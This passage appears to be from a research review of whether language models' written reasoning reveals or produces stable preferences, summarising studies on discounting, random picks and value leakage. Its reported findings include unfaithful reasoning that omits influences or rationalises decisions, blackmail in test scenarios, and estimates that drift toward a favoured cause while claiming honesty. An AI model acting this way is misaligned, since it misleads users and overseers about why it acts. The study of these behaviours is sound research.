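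Moral judgements seem to change less. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models' judgements of the same scenarios with and without thinking. Overall agreement between the models barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 21 scenarios that divided them most, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23, though the rise was not conclusive after correction for multiple tests. If the rise is real, it could come from shared cues in the scenarios or from values the models all learned from similar training. Average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so reasoning had little opportunity to change some models' answers.

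The ladder data would allow a more direct test of the claim about access. Researchers could fit utilities to GPT-5.4 Nano's answers without reasoning, then check whether these predict its answers with reasoning better than another model's utilities do. If they did, reasoning would probably be drawing on something particular to Nano. If both sets predicted equally well, Nano's more orderly answers could come from cues that any capable model would find in the text.

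## Whether the written reasoning produces the preference, and whether the preference carries over to other tasks

If reasoning only reveals preferences a model already has, the model may settle on an option before it writes anything, and its written reasoning may only justify the choice. If reasoning produces the preference, changing the reasoning should change the choice. Researchers can test which of these happens in several ways, but they have mostly used these tests on questions with better and worse answers.

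### Tests of what written reasoning does

In one test, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark in favour of one answer. If the model's answer moves towards the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only 25% to 39% of the time. The reasoning therefore often left out something that influenced the answer, but the reasoning may still have influenced the answer too. Newer models often ignore hints, as Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Leakage*, so the test has become less informative.

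A researcher can also cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the omitted reasoning probably didn't affect it. But the result depends on where the cut falls. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can either act or abstain, used probes to read the decision from the network's internal activity at four points in the reasoning. The decision usually formed after the halfway point, so a cut halfway through usually came before the model had decided.

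In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed a sentence from a model's reasoning, had the model rewrite everything after that point many times (resampling), and compared the choices that followed. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on what it did, so a model can write down a motive that barely influences its choice. The model tended to write planning sentences again after they were removed, but the outcome changed considerably when they were gone. Text that the researchers edited themselves had smaller and less stable effects than text resampled from the model. An experimenter who pastes in a contrary argument and sees no change may therefore underestimate how much reasoning matters.

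The most direct evidence that a model can make a choice before writing its reasoning comes from Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, and in some cases it predicted correctly before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the internal activity that the probe relied on, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model's reasoning then often rationalised the new decision.

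Reasoning can also change the choice. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b played 50 games at low reasoning effort and 50 at high effort. At high effort, its internal activity moved from a pattern associated with one option towards a pattern associated with another as evidence accumulated, while at low effort it stayed near the first pattern. But the game supplied new facts in each round, so this result is more about learning from evidence than about preference.

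The tests can help explain why reasoning models are consistent, because if a choice doesn't depend on the written reasoning, the reasoning can't be what makes it consistent. They would not settle the dispute over stable utilities, because a model could decide early or late whether or not it has lasting values. Before writing anything, it could compare lasting values or calculate from the prompt's cues. If it decides later, the text could be helping it extract figures or see which option better serves a lasting value.

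### Arguing for one option and choosing the other

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, applied some of these methods to a question with no single correct answer, which is whether to take a smaller sum today or a larger one later. They used a psychological questionnaire with 27 such choices. It measures impatience by a discount rate, k:

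value today = amount / (1 + k × days of delay).

In a human study with the same questionnaire, people without a drug addiction had a k of about 0.013. At that rate, $280 in 19 days is worth about $225 today.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answered as either a 35-year-old with a stable job or a person in treatment for heroin use. They either replied with one word, "now" or "later", or first reasoned in up to 200 tokens. This reasoning was prompted and did not come from the models' built-in reasoning mode.

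In the heroin role, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and gave a reason, but then answered "later", which meant $280 in 19 days. On another question, its written reasoning favored $47 today over $924 in 160 days, and it answered "now". When the later sum rose to $925, it wrote almost the same reasoning but answered "later".

Anyone with a cut-off must switch at some dollar, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues found this pair by searching for the sum at which the answer changed. The one-dollar reversal is therefore weak evidence for their suggestion that the model has no coherent preference. It is more telling that the argument supported "now" both times, even though the answer changed. The amount apparently affected the answer in a way the written reasoning didn't show, although the two passages differed slightly and those differences might have mattered. The study gives examples of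 such contradictions but no rate, so they could be rare.

The brief reasoning did coincide with large changes in behaviour. For each question, the researchers varied the later sum up to 20 times the immediate one and looked for a point where the model switched from one to the other. The table shows for how many of the 27 questions they found one.

| Model and role | Answers at once | Reasons briefly first |
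|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, stable job | 26 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin treatment | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, stable job | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin treatment | 9 | 13 |

Qwen3-4B often repeated a stock argument about immediate access to money and kept choosing "now", even when the later sum was 20 times larger. Reasoning made this model's choices less responsive to the amount. The instruction to reason also changed the prompt, so the written reasoning may not be the only cause.

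The switching points also count against a stable discount rate, k, because a chooser with a fixed k would switch at the same k on every question. When Qwen3-4B answered immediately in the stable-job role, the standard questionnaire gave a k of 0.0025, but the switching points had a median of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. This mismatch counts against the stable-utility account and against the version of the recomputation account in which the model applies one formula to the stated sums and delays. It fits a model that relies on crude rules or incidental text. Both models are small, however, and because both were playing a role, their answers may reflect ideas about other people's patience.

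The researchers also examined the internal activity of a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has no reasoning mode. They gave it 4,588 prompts that varied the sums, the delays and the time horizon, meaning the future date at which the outcome counts. In the model's internal activity, these horizons fell in order from seconds to centuries. The activity for sooner and later choices still overlapped at the token that ends the user's message, but had separated three tokens later, just before the model's first word. The researchers present these patterns as descriptive and did not test the separation formally.

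They also copied internal activity from a prompt with a deadline into one without a deadline, which could change the choice. Of the attention components, the one in layer 24 of 36 had the largest effect. Adding a fixed pattern of activity at layer 22 made the long-term option about 3.4 times as likely relative to the immediate one, on the researchers' measure. These results are evidence that the network's activity helps cause the choice. They don't explain Qwen3-4B's contradictions, because they come from another model and involve no written reasoning.

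Even a choice that forms before the model writes its first word may not express a stable value. When the Instruct model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, it took the later payment 96% of the time, and the order of the options had little effect. When the researchers added a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the six-month payment could meet, the model mostly took whichever option came first and gave the same answer in both orders in at most 6% of cases. Its choices without a deadline could reflect lasting patience or a rule of picking the largest figure. Reasoning made little difference to the choices without a deadline in the related hybrid Qwen3-4B, which took the later payment 99% of the time with reasoning off and 97% with it on.

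### Random picks that follow stated preferences

A stable utility should affect a model's behaviour even when nobody asks what it prefers. Betley and colleagues tested this with 100 leisure activities in and around Los Angeles, including hikes, museum visits and bear hunting. They asked models to rate each activity from 0 to 100, sampled four answers to each of five wordings, and averaged the 20 ratings.

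In a new conversation, the model then acted as a tiebreaker for a group of friends. It saw two of the activities and had to pick one at random. Over 10,000 pairings, an unbiased model would pick activities it liked about as often as those it disliked. The researchers measured bias as the correlation, across the 100 activities, between an activity's average rating and how often the model picked it.

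The model had either no tools, a clock that returned the time to a fraction of a second, or a tool that flipped a fair coin. Gemini ran at high reasoning effort and the other models at extra high.

| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

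A model could have used the clock to choose at random if it had fixed a rule before reading the time, such as taking the first option on an even number, but models often chose the rule afterwards. Opus 4.7 rated a climb up Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run it used an even number to mean the first option and picked the climb. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, so it used a different rule and picked the climb again. A coin makes this harder because heads usually means the first option, and no correlation in the coin column is clearly different from zero.

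Both the stable-utility account and the recomputation account predict that ratings will carry over to these picks. The recomputation account predicts this because the same description of the activity appears in both tasks, so if the words "bear hunting" lower the rating, they can also lower the chance of a pick. The result does show that the ratings aren't just a product of the rating format, since they predict behaviour in a task where the model is told to ignore its preferences.

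Another explanation is that the models were choosing what seemed best for the friends. Activities with low ratings tended to be riskier, costlier or more controversial, so the researchers asked for separate ratings of how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. For GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort without tools, these separate ratings correlated with the picks at 0.80, almost as strongly as the preference ratings did.

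The researchers then measured how well each rating predicted the picks after controlling for the other. Without tools, the remaining correlation in Opus 4.7 was 0.44 for preference and 0.08 for welfare, and in Gemini it was 0.39 and 0.03. In GPT-5.5 both correlations remained substantial, at 0.49 and 0.40. In Opus 4.8 welfare predicted the picks better than preference, at 0.35 against 0.14. Betley and colleagues conclude that preference typically fits better but that they can't rule out welfare. Some of the overlap between the two ratings may come from the questions, because one of the five preference wordings asks how much the model would like the user to do the activity.

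The distinction matters for understanding what the model values, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the two accounts, because concern for users could be a lasting value, or the model could work out the risk and drawbacks each time it reads a description.

### More effort and less bias

The bias in random picks fell as reasoning effort rose in both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with or without tools. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 still had a strong bias without tools, and its correlation was 0.81 at high effort and 0.82 at extra high.

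Whether the model wrote any reasoning doesn't fully explain the decline. Without tools, Opus 4.8 reasoned in 66% of its answers at low effort, 78% at extra-high effort and 99% at maximum. But its bias was about the same in answers with and without reasoning. Betley and colleagues suggest that models may intend to be unbiased but need enough reasoning to correct for an implicit preference.

A model that perfectly follows the instruction to pick at random will do so regardless of its preferences, so a weaker bias here doesn't mean a weaker preference. The decline in bias fits two explanations. Defenders of stable utilities can say that reasoning helps the model set its values aside. On the recomputation account, reasoning makes the model base its choice on the instruction to be random instead of on how pleasant the options are.

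Comparing long and short reasoning at a single effort setting can also mislead, as another task in *Value Leakage* shows. The researchers asked models for estimates such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend, and that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, and each side was the good one in half of the trials. If p is the share of estimates on the good side, then

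bias = 2 × (p − 0.5).

About 90% of Opus 4.8's estimates favoured the good cause (a bias of about 0.8), compared with 58% of GPT-5.6's (a bias of 0.16).

In most models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. But models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 finished on the good side in 92% of cases when its first estimate was on the good side, and in 48% when it wasn't. Longer reasoning therefore includes more cases that started on the bad side, so it would look less biased even if length had no effect. For this reason, Betley and colleagues warn against treating the correlation as straightforward evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias.

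Changing the effort setting avoids this problem, because the researcher chooses it before the model makes any estimate. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were all less biased at maximum effort than at high effort, which is better evidence of a causal effect.

The estimates also bear on whether reasoning produces an answer or justifies one. In every model, the first estimate in the reasoning was less biased than the final answer. When any answer under 40 million would trigger a donation to the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 moved from 54 million spots to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, while repeatedly claiming to give its honest estimate. The model evidently had not settled on a number at the start, so the reasoning helped produce it, but the revisions kept moving towards the outcome the model favoured. For most Claude models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning.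 They also checked the full reasoning of Opus 4.8, where the model almost never acknowledged the influence.

Both accounts can also explain this bias. A model would favour the good cause if it valued good outcomes or if it responded to the words "good" and "bad" in the prompt. The bias persisted in several models when UNICEF replaced the good cause and there was no bad cause, so in those models it doesn't depend on those two words, but they could be responding to the name of a well-known charity.

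### Other tasks without a question about preference

Most of the remaining tasks in *Value Leakage* don't begin with a stated preference. In one, a user was deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one and asked only for relevant research papers, with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape a dull job in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. This looks like a preference for Anthropic affecting a task that never mentions one, but the researchers inferred the preference from the biased answers, so the result can't show that a preference the model states elsewhere carries over. The difference could also arise because the company's name prompts favourable associations each time it appears.

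An exploratory experiment on persistence compared models' behaviour with their separate ratings. Models had to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and the researchers counted how many times each model tried before giving up. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to get $10. The ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were at most 17 recipients, so Gemini's correlation could easily be due to chance. Persistence differs more from a rating than a choice between two activities does, so the Opus result is some evidence that the preference carries over to other tasks. However, the recipient's name appears in both tasks, so the recomputation account remains possible.

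Other studies found that preferences carried over poorly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average, but the paper reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. Lasting values should also motivate a model to act, so this gap is evidence against the view that models have stable utilities.

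*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the weights that models give to different goals in standard preference questions with the weights implied by their moves in strategic games. Every model gave a high weight to environmental outcomes in the questions but a much lower one in the games, where the models also gave less weight to their partner's payoff. The stable-utility account predicts similar weights in both settings, while the recomputation account allows them to change with what each prompt emphasises. The result therefore favours recomputation, but not decisively, because a good move in a game also depends on what the other player is likely to do.
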